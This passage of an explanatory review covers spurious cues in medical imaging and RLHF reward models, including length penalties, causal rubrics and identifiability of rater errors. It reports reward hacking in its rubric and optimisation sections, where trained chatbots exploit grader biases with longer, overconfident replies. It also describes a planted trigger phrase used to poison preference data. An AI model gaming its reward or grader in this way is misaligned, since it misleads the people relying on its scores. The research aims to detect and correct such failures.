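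2. Keep the classifier fixed and adjust the layer to meet three goals. f(x) should stay close to *x*, pictures with the same compression setting should have less similar representations, and the classifier should give every setting the same probability.

They repeat both steps ten times because each new classifier may find traces that the previous one missed. The table compares this correction with the random alterations for the same type of network trained on ImageNet. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy depend on whether each trace helps or misleads the network.

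| Remedy | Object recognition | Compression | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Random alterations | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The linear layer learned only from compression settings, yet it also made the network less sensitive to resizing and camera type. It also reduced the sensitivity of widely used models such as CLIP and often improved their accuracy on unusual pictures. However, it sometimes made models that were less sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2, perform worse.

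Hospitals would find this harder to apply to belief cues because they can't reprocess an X-ray to show what it would look like if the doctor had been less worried. Compression is easier to vary because anyone can compress the same picture in several ways, whatever it shows. If a hospital used its records of who had a portable X-ray as labels, the layer might remove signs of serious illness along with signs of the machine, much as ComBat does.

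### Does removing one cue strengthen the others?

Stojnić and colleagues note that their result contradicts earlier work. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), found that suppressing one shortcut tends to strengthen another. They made pictures of city cars and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

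| Training method | Accuracy lost, misleading background | Accuracy lost, misleading object | Accuracy lost, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 points | 11 points | 69 points |
| Balanced by object | 60 points | None | 62 points |
| Balanced by background | None | 36 points | 36 points |

Balancing the data by one cue made the network much more vulnerable to the other. Balancing it by both cues solved most of the problem but left so few pictures that overall accuracy fell from 98% to 71%.

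The first two columns may exaggerate how much the network's reliance on the other cue grew. In the pictures with a misleading background, the object still indicated the right answer. A standard network could use the object to offset the background, but a network that had learned to ignore the object could not. It would therefore do worse even if it gave the background no more weight than the standard network did. When both cues were misleading, balancing by either one helped.

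The effect was much smaller on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Many training pictures of cardboard boxes have a watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures raised a standard network's accuracy on boxes by 30 points. Training meant to reduce the network's reliance on texture increased the gain to 36 points.

Several differences between the studies may explain why they disagree. Compression, resizing and camera processing all alter fine detail, so a network may detect them with the same features. In support of this, Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose compression predicted their content, and found that its deeper layers also kept information about resizing, although resizing had not been linked to content. A cow and its background, by contrast, look different and are in different parts of the picture, so a network may detect them with separate features.

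The cases also differ in how much a replacement cue would improve training performance. A network that could no longer use the cow could still use a background that was right 95% of the time, while compression in ordinary ImageNet pictures is only weakly linked to their content (a Cramér's V of 0.047). The linear layer's training doesn't use the content labels, so it doesn't favour a replacement cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because training with random alterations did use the labels and still weakened several traces.

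The two findings are compatible if suppressing one cue also weakens cues that share its features, but still lets the network rely on cues that don't. Neither study tested this explanation directly, for example by checking whether a network that ignores compression relies more on backgrounds. If this explanation is right, hiding the way a scanner makes images look might also hide its compression, but wouldn't stop the network from relying on a chest tube.

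Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. This cut the three accuracy losses to 2, 3 and 6 points while keeping overall accuracy at 97%. The developer still has to know what kinds of cue to expect.

### When the process and the label coincide

Every method that rebalances data needs some exceptions to the pattern, such as sick patients on the fixed machine. If all the sick patients were on one machine and all the well ones on the other, there would be no exceptions to give extra weight to. The early COVID-19 datasets were like this, and *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* calls the equivalent design in genetics extreme "yet not uncommon".

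Suppose a measurement is 10 units lower in the sick group. The disease may have lowered it by 10, the scanner used for that group may have, or each may have contributed 5. All three explanations fit the data equally well, however many patients there are. A method that removes everything related to the scanner also removes the effect of the disease, while preserving everything related to the disease leaves the scanner's effect in the data. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes methods that can return "no answer" when conventional corrections would give a wrong one.

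Jabbour and colleagues seem to have escaped this problem, even though age and heart failure coincided perfectly in their training data, by adding outside information in the form of pneumonia labels that were unrelated to age. Another way to add information is to scan the same volunteers, or a test object with known properties, on every machine. Nieto and colleagues note that this is costly and that the equipment can change over time. It also measures only the machine's effect on an image. The volunteers go to every scanner because the study requires it, so their scans contain no information about how a doctor's suspicion would have affected the choice of scanner.

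## How can these signals be removed from reward models?

Developers of reward models can change how their data arise, which hospitals mostly can't do. They decide which replies raters compare, what the raters see and how long they have. If unwanted cues remain, developers can change how the reward model learns from the ratings, or replace the ratings with explicit criteria.

### Changing how raters work

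| Change | What it should remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes both replies | Preference for one model's style | Differences in length, tone and content |
| Both replies have the same length | Reward for length | Any taste for length the model already had |
| Raters don't see who wrote a reply | Opinions about the author | A recognisable style |
| Random order on the screen | Bonus for whatever is usually on the left | Noise from careless clicks |
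| More time and tools for checking | Some factual mistakes | Mistakes that survive checking |
| Questions with known answers | Raters' tastes and mistakes | Cues that correlate with correctness |

Each change can be tested directly by having raters judge the same replies with and without it, but most of the evidence is weaker than that. The case for showing replies in random order, for example, rests on arithmetic about screen position. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues on hurried raters suggests that more time would change some verdicts, but it doesn't show how many. Requiring raters to justify their choices would not obviously reduce a preference for length, because MultiPref's workers had to do so and still favoured verbose replies more than the raters in LMArena or PRISM did.

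Using one model for both replies does not guarantee clean data either. A single model wrote all the replies in Community Alignment, which still seems to contain a misleading cue against sustainability. Matching replies for length keeps the data from rewarding length, but it doesn't teach the reward model to ignore length, because length cancels out of every comparison.

When problems have known answers, the labels don't have to depend on a rater's opinion. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used test pairs of mathematics solutions in which one model had written both solutions and the correct one counted as better. Standard reward models trained on data from the same earlier project as the test pairs still gave longer solutions lower scores. Perhaps wrong solutions tend to be longer, in which case length would predict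 the label without reflecting anyone's taste.

### Length correction

The simplest correction to a reward model subtracts a fixed price for length:

corrected score = score − α × length.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses this correction as a baseline, with α = 0.001 per character. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. A 200-character reply answers the question and scores 1.8. Another reply gives the same answer plus 900 characters on the history of eggs, and scores 2.3. The correction reduces the scores to 1.6 and 1.2, so the short reply now scores higher.

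Now suppose the question is how to replace a light switch, and the extra 900 characters explain how to turn off the power first. The correction uses only scores and lengths, so if those are the same as before, it again picks the short reply, which is now the wrong choice.

Developers can estimate from data how much to correct scores for length, instead of guessing. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve relating score to length and uses it to correct the scores. Across all replies to one set of questions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same question, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter replies, and for three of those four the link with length was stronger than before. This is probably because some questions need longer answers than others. Those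 differences affect the correlation across all replies, but they cancel when a reward model compares two replies to the same question.

The paper also trained a small Llama chatbot with a reward model and a length penalty, using four runs for each size of penalty.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
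| AUC of that confidence for picking out correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a quiz | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the chatbot's replies, but the chatbot also became more confident and less accurate. The paper attributes this to the penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models' tendency to reward confident wording. Shorter replies may also leave less room to work out an answer, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores and the length of replies would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

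### Causal rubrics

Instead of listing what should not matter, a developer can list what should. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome, which expands an existing preference dataset:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites rejected replies to improve one attribute at a time, and chosen replies to worsen one. In each pair of original and rewrite, the better version counts as the winner.
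3. The researchers attach pairs of replies to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Two replies about baking bread are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so the longer one should earn no bonus.
4. They keep the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Let *d* be the difference between the two scores and σ the logistic function. A pair with a winner has the usual penalty, −log σ(d). A tie has the penalty

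−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The method assumes that true quality depends only on the listed attributes, and that Gemini can change one without disturbing the others. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes under idealised conditions, including that spurious attributes stay the same when a listed one changes. This condition does not hold in practice, since making a reply clearer can also change its length, so the researchers added the ties.

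A reward model could satisfy all the ties by learning to ignore length in irrelevant replies while still rewarding it in relevant ones. The test results suggest that Crome does more than this. reWordBench alters the text of RewardBench in ways that mostly shouldn't change the verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces around punctuation. RRM, an earlier method, adds replies to other questions.

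| Training method | New pairs from the training dataset | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome did worse on pairs from its own training dataset, as one would expect if it had stopped using cues that predict those raters' choices, though the difference is small. These models read both replies together. When they scored each reply separately, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

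### Penalising known shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure several suspected shortcuts in every reply and change the training penalty in two ways. The first replaces the difference *d* with d − λ₁K, where

K = Σ αⱼ × exp(−(difference in shortcut j)² / ωⱼ²),

the weights αⱼ sum to 1, and ωⱼ sets how large a difference counts as large. *K* is 1 when two replies match on every shortcut and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The model therefore has to produce a larger gap for matching pairs, where only other differences can help it. The second change adds λ₂ times the squared correlation between the scores and each shortcut, calculated over a batch of replies.

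Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the first change gives matching pairs at most about 10% more weight in training. The second change probably contributes more to the paper's most striking result, that the scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

The gains in accuracy were small. The model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 87.0% for the best competitor, and 71.0% against 70.1% on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate style from substance. It was right on 90.6% of RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 46.9% of the hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. *SteerRM* (2026) attributes the near-random scores of many reward models on the hard pairs to reliance on style. The low correlations therefore don't show that style had stopped mattering. Like the length correction, the correlations pool replies to different prompts, so they can miss style's effect within a pair.

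### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, does not require a list of shortcuts. It turns the language model's representation of a reply into two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Training minimises

L(preference) + 0.001 × [I(causal) + I(non-causal) + L(rebuild)] − 0.05 × L(adversary).

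The first term is the usual penalty for mispredicting raters' choices. The *I* terms limit how much information each part can hold, and L(rebuild) is the error in reconstructing the original representation from both parts. The last term trains the network so that a second predictor, the adversary, fails to guess raters' choices from the non-causal part.

It is unclear why this should remove shortcuts. A shortcut predicts the raters' choices, so the adversary could use any shortcut in the non-causal part. The last term therefore pushes shortcuts out of that part, which leaves only the causal part to hold them. The limit on information may remove some shortcuts from the causal part, but it doesn't distinguish them from good reasons.

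Even so, the method did well in tests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. When only one reply in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of reply. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. CausalRM's scores for mathematical solutions also varied less with length than those of two methods designed to correct for length. Without the adversary, CausalRM's scores varied about four times as much, so the adversary helps, even if the stated reasoning does not explain how.

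### Who decides what is spurious?

*Reward Bias Substitution* formally defines an attribute as spurious if it gives no further information about the reply's true quality once the prompt and all the other listed attributes are known. Applying this definition requires a measure of true quality, and the result depends on which other attributes are listed. For example, length might be spurious if "completeness" is listed but relevant if it isn't.

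In Ye and colleagues' method, the researchers decide which signals to remove. Among other measurements, they use GPT-4o to rate each reply for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. But training a reward model to ignore helpfulness would defeat its purpose in most applications. The researchers acknowledge that the method works better when the shortcuts are known in advance.

In Crome, Gemini lists the attributes that matter, and anything it leaves off counts as spurious. If the list includes thoroughness, Gemini's "improved" replies will probably be longer, and the reward model will learn to favour length again. If the list omits warmth, the ties may teach the reward model to ignore something users want. Gemini's own writing style should be less of a problem, because its rewrites are preferred when they improve a reply and rejected when they worsen one. When Srivastava and colleagues used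 the weaker Gemma 3 instead of Gemini, accuracy fell to 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Both models come from Google, so this doesn't show what would happen with a model that would list different attributes.

CausalRM uses the training labels to determine which signals to remove. These labels are its only source of information about quality, so it would treat a mistake that all the raters share as a good reason to prefer a response.

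Automatic searches can find candidate signals to remove, but people still have to decide which ones are flaws. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark without a list of known biases and found that length and formatting were among the strongest cues. In the benchmark's safety section, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, which may be what makes a reply to a dangerous request the better one. *BiasReducer* (2026) looks for patterns inside the reward model, but it starts from attributes that its developers chose, such as length and confidence.

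### What happens under optimization

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of replies, whereas a chatbot in training produces new replies and moves towards whichever ones score highest. Yang and colleagues measured performance in both settings, using mathematics problems from outside the training data.

| Reward model | Picks the better of two solutions | Chatbot's correct answers after training |
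|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models differ by less than a point in the middle column, but the chatbots trained on them differ by almost 39 points. GoalRM has the lowest benchmark score but produced the second-best chatbot. The chatbot trained on InfoRM, which limits information without splitting the representation, often did not give a final answer in the required format. Some of the chatbot's collapse may therefore be due to formatting more than mathematical errors, but the reward model kept giving it high scores.

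Choosing the best of several replies is a milder form of optimization. When each reward model chose from 32 replies, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the standard model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. On harmful requests, however, having more replies to choose from made every reward model do worse. As the number of replies rose from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose less with Crome (from 32% to 39%) than with the standard model (from 33% to 42%).

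*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set of replies can show whether a correction has succeeded, shifted the problem to another cue or gone too far, even if the true quality of every reply is known. The outcome of training also depends on the starting chatbot. Under the usual objective, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(reward / β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its original behaviour, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If overconfident replies earn 2 extra points and β is 0.5, their odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With the same reward model, and therefore the same benchmark score, a chatbot that was overconfident in 0.1% of its replies ends at 5%, while one that started at 10% ends at 86%.

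To test whether a correction works, the paper recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to choose among their replies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published works it surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had worked. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five the fall appeared only in the paper's own re-test.

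### Replacing the raters' preferences

When a question has a checkable answer, developers can reward correctness directly and do without a reward model. For open-ended questions, many now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether a reply meets each one, and the reward is

(weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight.

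A rubric makes the developer's idea of quality explicit, but a grader model still has to judge whether each reply meets it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared such graders with a panel of three stronger models on the same replies and rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Changing the grader can therefore change many labels even when the criteria stay the same.

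They then trained a chatbot with each grader and looked at the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors across all runs, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several requirements when the reply met only some of them.

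A better grader does not fix a poor rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even with the stronger grader in that study, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that a reply could meet by including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. The trained chatbot wrote longer replies that made more claims, and factual correctness declined. In effect, the rubric had brought back the reward for length. Judges without a rubric have their own preferences, so their choices are not the truth either, but the disagreement shows how much the choice of criteria matters.

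Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the chatbot's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the chatbot can't tailor its replies to a fixed list. The paper measures exploitation as a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge can't make this gap grow. But if both judges overrate confident or thorough-looking replies, a chatbot can exploit that shared bias without widening the gap.

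## Can data alone separate the fact from the collector's belief?

When all the sick patients are on one scanner and all the well ones on another, no amount of data can show whether the disease or the scanner changed the images. This is a problem of identification, because two different accounts of the world would produce exactly the same data. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, distinguish it from estimation, the problem of accurately recovering the right account from a limited sample. A larger sample helps only with estimation.

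Suppose a rater approves 50% of a model's answers. Perhaps half of the answers are right and the rater never makes a mistake. Or perhaps 60% are right, and the rater approves 75% of the right ones and 12.5% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 50% in both cases, so collecting more ratings would not show which is true.

### A blood test that nobody ordered

Shahin and colleagues study identification in hospital records. In their example, a lactate column uses −1 for patients who had no test, so it also records whether a doctor ordered the test for each patient. This would be true even if doctors ordered the test by coin toss.

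Since orders alone can predict survival, an analyst might want to know how much of the column's predictive power comes from lactate and how much from the doctor's decision. Shahin and colleagues prove that a single dataset is not enough to determine this. They assume that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and some chance of not being tested, and that once the patient's condition and hospital are known, the order adds no information about the outcome. They allow the doctor's decision to depend on the patient's lactate in any way.

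Suppose 100 patients had no test and 10 of them died. Perhaps nearly all of those 10 had high lactate and nearly all the survivors had low lactate, so the test would have predicted the deaths well. Or perhaps lactate had nothing to do with death in this group. The hospital's records would be the same either way. In general, the information that lactate gives about death, once the order is known, could be as low as

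P(tested) × I(death; lactate | tested)

or higher by almost P(untested) × H(death | untested), where H measures the uncertainty about who dies. The range disappears only if everyone has the test or if there is no uncertainty about death among the untested.

Coding the missing lactate values differently does not help. If analysts keep only the tested patients, every remaining patient has an order, so they can't measure what the order adds. If they fill in plausible values, the answer depends on how they chose those values. Partial information decomposition splits what two variables reveal about a third into shared and separate parts. With −1 in place of the missing values, every standard version assigns the order no separate contribution, even if the measured lactate levels predict nothing. The order can still be an excellent predictor, but the data don't determine how much of the prediction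 to attribute to the order and how much to the lactate level.

### Comparing hospitals

Another strategy is to compare hospitals, since biology should be the same everywhere while doctors' habits differ. By shared biology, Shahin and colleagues mean that patients in the same physical state have the same chance of an outcome at every hospital. Researchers can't observe the full physical state, so they use a summary, such as a model's "high risk" flag. Patients with the same flag will have the same death rate at every hospital if three conditions hold:

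- biology is shared;
- given a patient's physical state and hospital, the flag and the test orders reveal nothing more about the outcome;
- among patients with the same flag, the mix of physical states is the same at every hospital.

If the death rates differ, at least one condition is false, but the comparison doesn't show which. Shahin and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for two hospitals, applied here to 1,000 patients at each. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at the first and 70% at the second. The flag is right for 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without it. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it.

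| Flagged patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths | 216 + 14 = 230 | 504 + 6 = 510 |
| Death rate | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The gap is 9.6 points before rounding, although the biology is identical. Flagged patients die more often at the second hospital because fewer of them are false alarms.

Suppose instead that the flag is never wrong, that 34% of patients at the first hospital and 66% at the second have sepsis, and that differences in care make patients at the second hospital 9.6 points more likely to die, whether or not they have sepsis. The numbers of flags and deaths would be exactly the same as before. But if a patient with sepsis moved from the first hospital to the second, their risk of death would stay the same under the earlier account and rise by 9.6 points under this one. Data on about 340 flagged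 patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap in deaths, but no amount of the same data would show which account is correct.

Equal death rates don't establish shared biology either. Suppose 70% of flagged patients die at both hospitals. Every flagged patient at one hospital might have a 70% risk, while differences in care at the other might raise the risk to 80% for half of them and lower it to 60% for the rest. Shahin and colleagues point out that such cancellation would be a coincidence, so equal rates lend some support to the three conditions together. Unequal rates are weaker evidence against shared biology than they appear, because the rates almost always differ even under shared biology if the hospitals have different patients and the summary is imperfect.

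An outside estimate of how often the flag is wrong would help. In this example, shared biology could explain a gap of at most 7.5 points if the flag were wrong for 5% of patients, and up to 16 points if it were wrong for 10%. Shared biology could explain a gap of 9.6 points only if the flag were wrong for at least 6.3% of patients, and a separate study could check that error rate.

### What restores identification

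Giving every patient a test removes the doctor's decision, but not the differences between the hospitals' patients. But if the test also captures everything about a patient's state that affects the outcome, works the same way everywhere, and finds patients in every state at every hospital, researchers can compare patients with the same result and see directly whether their death rates differ. In the example, a perfect sepsis test would show that 30% and 70% of patients had sepsis and that the flag was wrong 10% of the time.

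Two imperfect tests can also be enough. Shahin and colleagues prove this for an illness that is either present or absent, when everyone takes both tests and the hospitals have different rates of illness. Each test must do better than guessing and have the same error rates at both hospitals. The tests' errors must also be independent of each other and of the outcome, given whether the person is ill.

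The result is plausible because the data provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The six unknowns are the rate of illness at each hospital and each test's error rates for sick and for well patients. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so each hospital provides three independent numbers, and the two hospitals together provide six. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, which credits the approach to Hui and Walter, gives the alternative of using three tests in a single population, with seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

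The test results provide only as many numbers as there are unknowns, so they can't also be used to check that the errors are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that the errors are often dependent, because different tests may measure the same substance or may all work better in severe cases. Ignoring this biases the estimates. Shahin and colleagues argue that these assumptions are at least about laboratory tests rather than how each hospital treats its patients, so laboratory knowledge can support them.

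### A positive result for reward models

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat a prompt and its reply as generated by hidden features, some of them spurious, and prove that the information in the non-spurious ones can be recovered from data, with one theorem for a known cue and another for an unknown one.

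When a cue is known, the developer records a measure of it, such as the length of each reply. The non-spurious features are defined as the largest set of features that is statistically independent of that cue. Ng and colleagues assume that the text determines all the hidden features exactly, and that anything involving the spurious features varies with the cue. Under these assumptions, if a model fits the data perfectly and keeps one part of its representation independent of the cue, that part contains all the non-spurious information and nothing else.

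When the cue is unknown, the theorem uses several raters, each of whose scores is a weighted sum of some of the features plus random noise. The weights must vary enough between raters, which requires at least as many raters as features. The theorem recovers the features that every rater uses. If one rater rewards accuracy, clarity and length, and another rewards accuracy, clarity and lists, it recovers accuracy and clarity. The recovered features are exactly the non-spurious ones only if every rater uses all the non-spurious features and no spurious feature influences every rater. If every rater rewards length, the theorem recovers length too, and Ng and colleagues describe such a unanimous spurious factor as "indistinguishable from a true causal one".

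Their experiments cover only the case where the cue is known. On artificial data, the recovered features matched the true ones well but not perfectly (an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). In a test of sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to correct answers more often than to wrong ones. As they varied how common the phrase was in the test data, their reward model's lowest accuracy was 63%, which is better than a standard model's 47% but still not far above guessing. The experiment is also not a clean test of the theorem, because if the phrase was the recorded cue, correctness was not independent of it and would count as spurious under the theorem's own definition.

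### Why the results do not contradict each other

| | Shahin and colleagues | Ng and colleagues, known cue | Ng and colleagues, many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record determine the hidden facts? | No | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |
| Can the facts be linked to the unwanted influence? | Yes, in any way | No, by definition | Yes, but no spurious feature may influence every rater |
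| What form do outcomes or scores take? | Any | The theorem doesn't use them | A weighted sum of features |
| What extra information is there? | None | A record of the cue | Many raters with different habits |
| What can one recover? | Neither the division of credit nor shared biology | Whatever is unrelated to the cue | Whatever all the raters use |

The second row matters most. Suppose a hospital applied the known-cue method to its records, with the lactate order as the cue. Doctors order lactate for patients who may have sepsis, so sepsis is not independent of the order, and the method would discard it as spurious. The theorem would still be true, but the method would recover only what is unrelated to the doctor's decision. Similarly, if thorough replies tend to be longer, using length as the cue would discard thoroughness too.

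The method therefore can't separate a fact from a belief cue that tracks the fact. It works where the two are unrelated, but they rarely are when the collector is competent. The first row matters too, because if the record doesn't determine an untested patient's lactate, no function of the record can recover it.

Both papers get positive results by adding assumptions that rule out the rival account. The theorem about many raters resembles the one about two tests, since both need several imperfect sources that don't all go wrong together.

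### Raters who share a mistake

Neither paper deals with raters who are wrong about facts, so applying the results to such raters is an inference. In this case, the correctness of an answer corresponds to the illness, and a rater's verdict is an imperfect test for it. An expert's check corresponds to the lactate test, because somebody decides which answers get checked.

If experts check only the answers that look suspicious, their findings don't describe the rest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this kind of problem, in which a decision-maker such as a judge decides whose outcome becomes known and may use information that isn't in the data. In general, the data can then only narrow the answer to a range. To get an exact answer, the paper assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded information,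 and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

Checking a random sample satisfies both conditions by design, so it can serve the same purpose as a test done for everyone. If experts check 400 random labels and find 80 wrong, about 20% of all the labels are wrong, give or take 4 points. This estimate does not correct the unchecked labels, and it depends on the experts being right. If the tampering in the vault fools them too, a human simulator that copies their beliefs will also fit the checked answers.

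Adding ordinary raters is cheaper. For yes-or-no labels, Hanada and Futami show that one rater is generally not enough, that two are enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of true "yes" answers, and that three are enough without such groups. The results for two and three raters require the raters' errors to be independent given the true answer.

Hanada and Futami also tried their method on real labels, using pictures that had each been classified by three people, with the labels reduced to animal or vehicle. Adjusting a model's stated probabilities to match the average response made them fit the responses better but the reference labels worse. Their correction had the opposite effect. This is encouraging, but people seldom share a false belief about whether a picture shows an animal.

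Suppose all the raters have the same belief about each question, and each misreports it at random 10% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are equally common. In one world the shared belief is always true, and in another it is wrong on 20% of the questions, equally often in each direction. Two raters agree on 82% of questions in both worlds, and three raters all agree on 73%. The pattern of answers is identical for any number of raters, so the method estimates that each rater is 90% accurate in both worlds. That figure is how often a rater correctly reports the shared belief. In the second world, the raters' real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

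AI judges don't make independent errors either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5.

The result stays below 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, however large *n* becomes. Choosing better judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. For human raters, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors with a common cause, such as distressing working conditions, can remain after averaging. The paper supports this with a mathematical argument and illustrative numbers, not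 measurements.

### Mistakes and tastes

Experts can check whether a program crashes, but they can't directly check what a rater wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell their wishes from their mistakes in pursuing them. Any set of wishes fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person reasons. For example, a rater who always picks the longer reply may like length, may dislike it and choose badly every time, or may not care.

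Preferring the simplest explanation of people's behavior doesn't solve this. One of the simplest is that whatever people do is exactly what they want, and they never make mistakes. An explanation that reverses both their wishes and their reasoning is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer has to add assumptions about people that can't be learned from observation.

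Even without mistakes, comparisons can leave both the average quality of replies and the spread of opinions about them undetermined. If the difference in average quality between two replies doubled from 1 point to 2 and opinions varied twice as much, the better reply would win just as often. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, under its model, comparisons can't separate the average from the spread, but the two can be separated with two absolute thresholds, such as whether a reply is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

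A developer can also intervene instead of only watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user sees a 70% success rate and behaves exactly like an accurate user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. Nobody could tell the two users apart by watching their choices, no matter for how long.

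Biechy and colleagues then make the option fail many times in a row. An accurate user gives it up, but a user with a strong confirmation bias discounts the failures of a trusted option and keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every bias, because a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure reacts to a run of failures just as an accurate user would. An intervention therefore helps only if the rival accounts predict different responses to it. With raters, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half the facts, which should change verdicts based on mistakes but not those based on taste.
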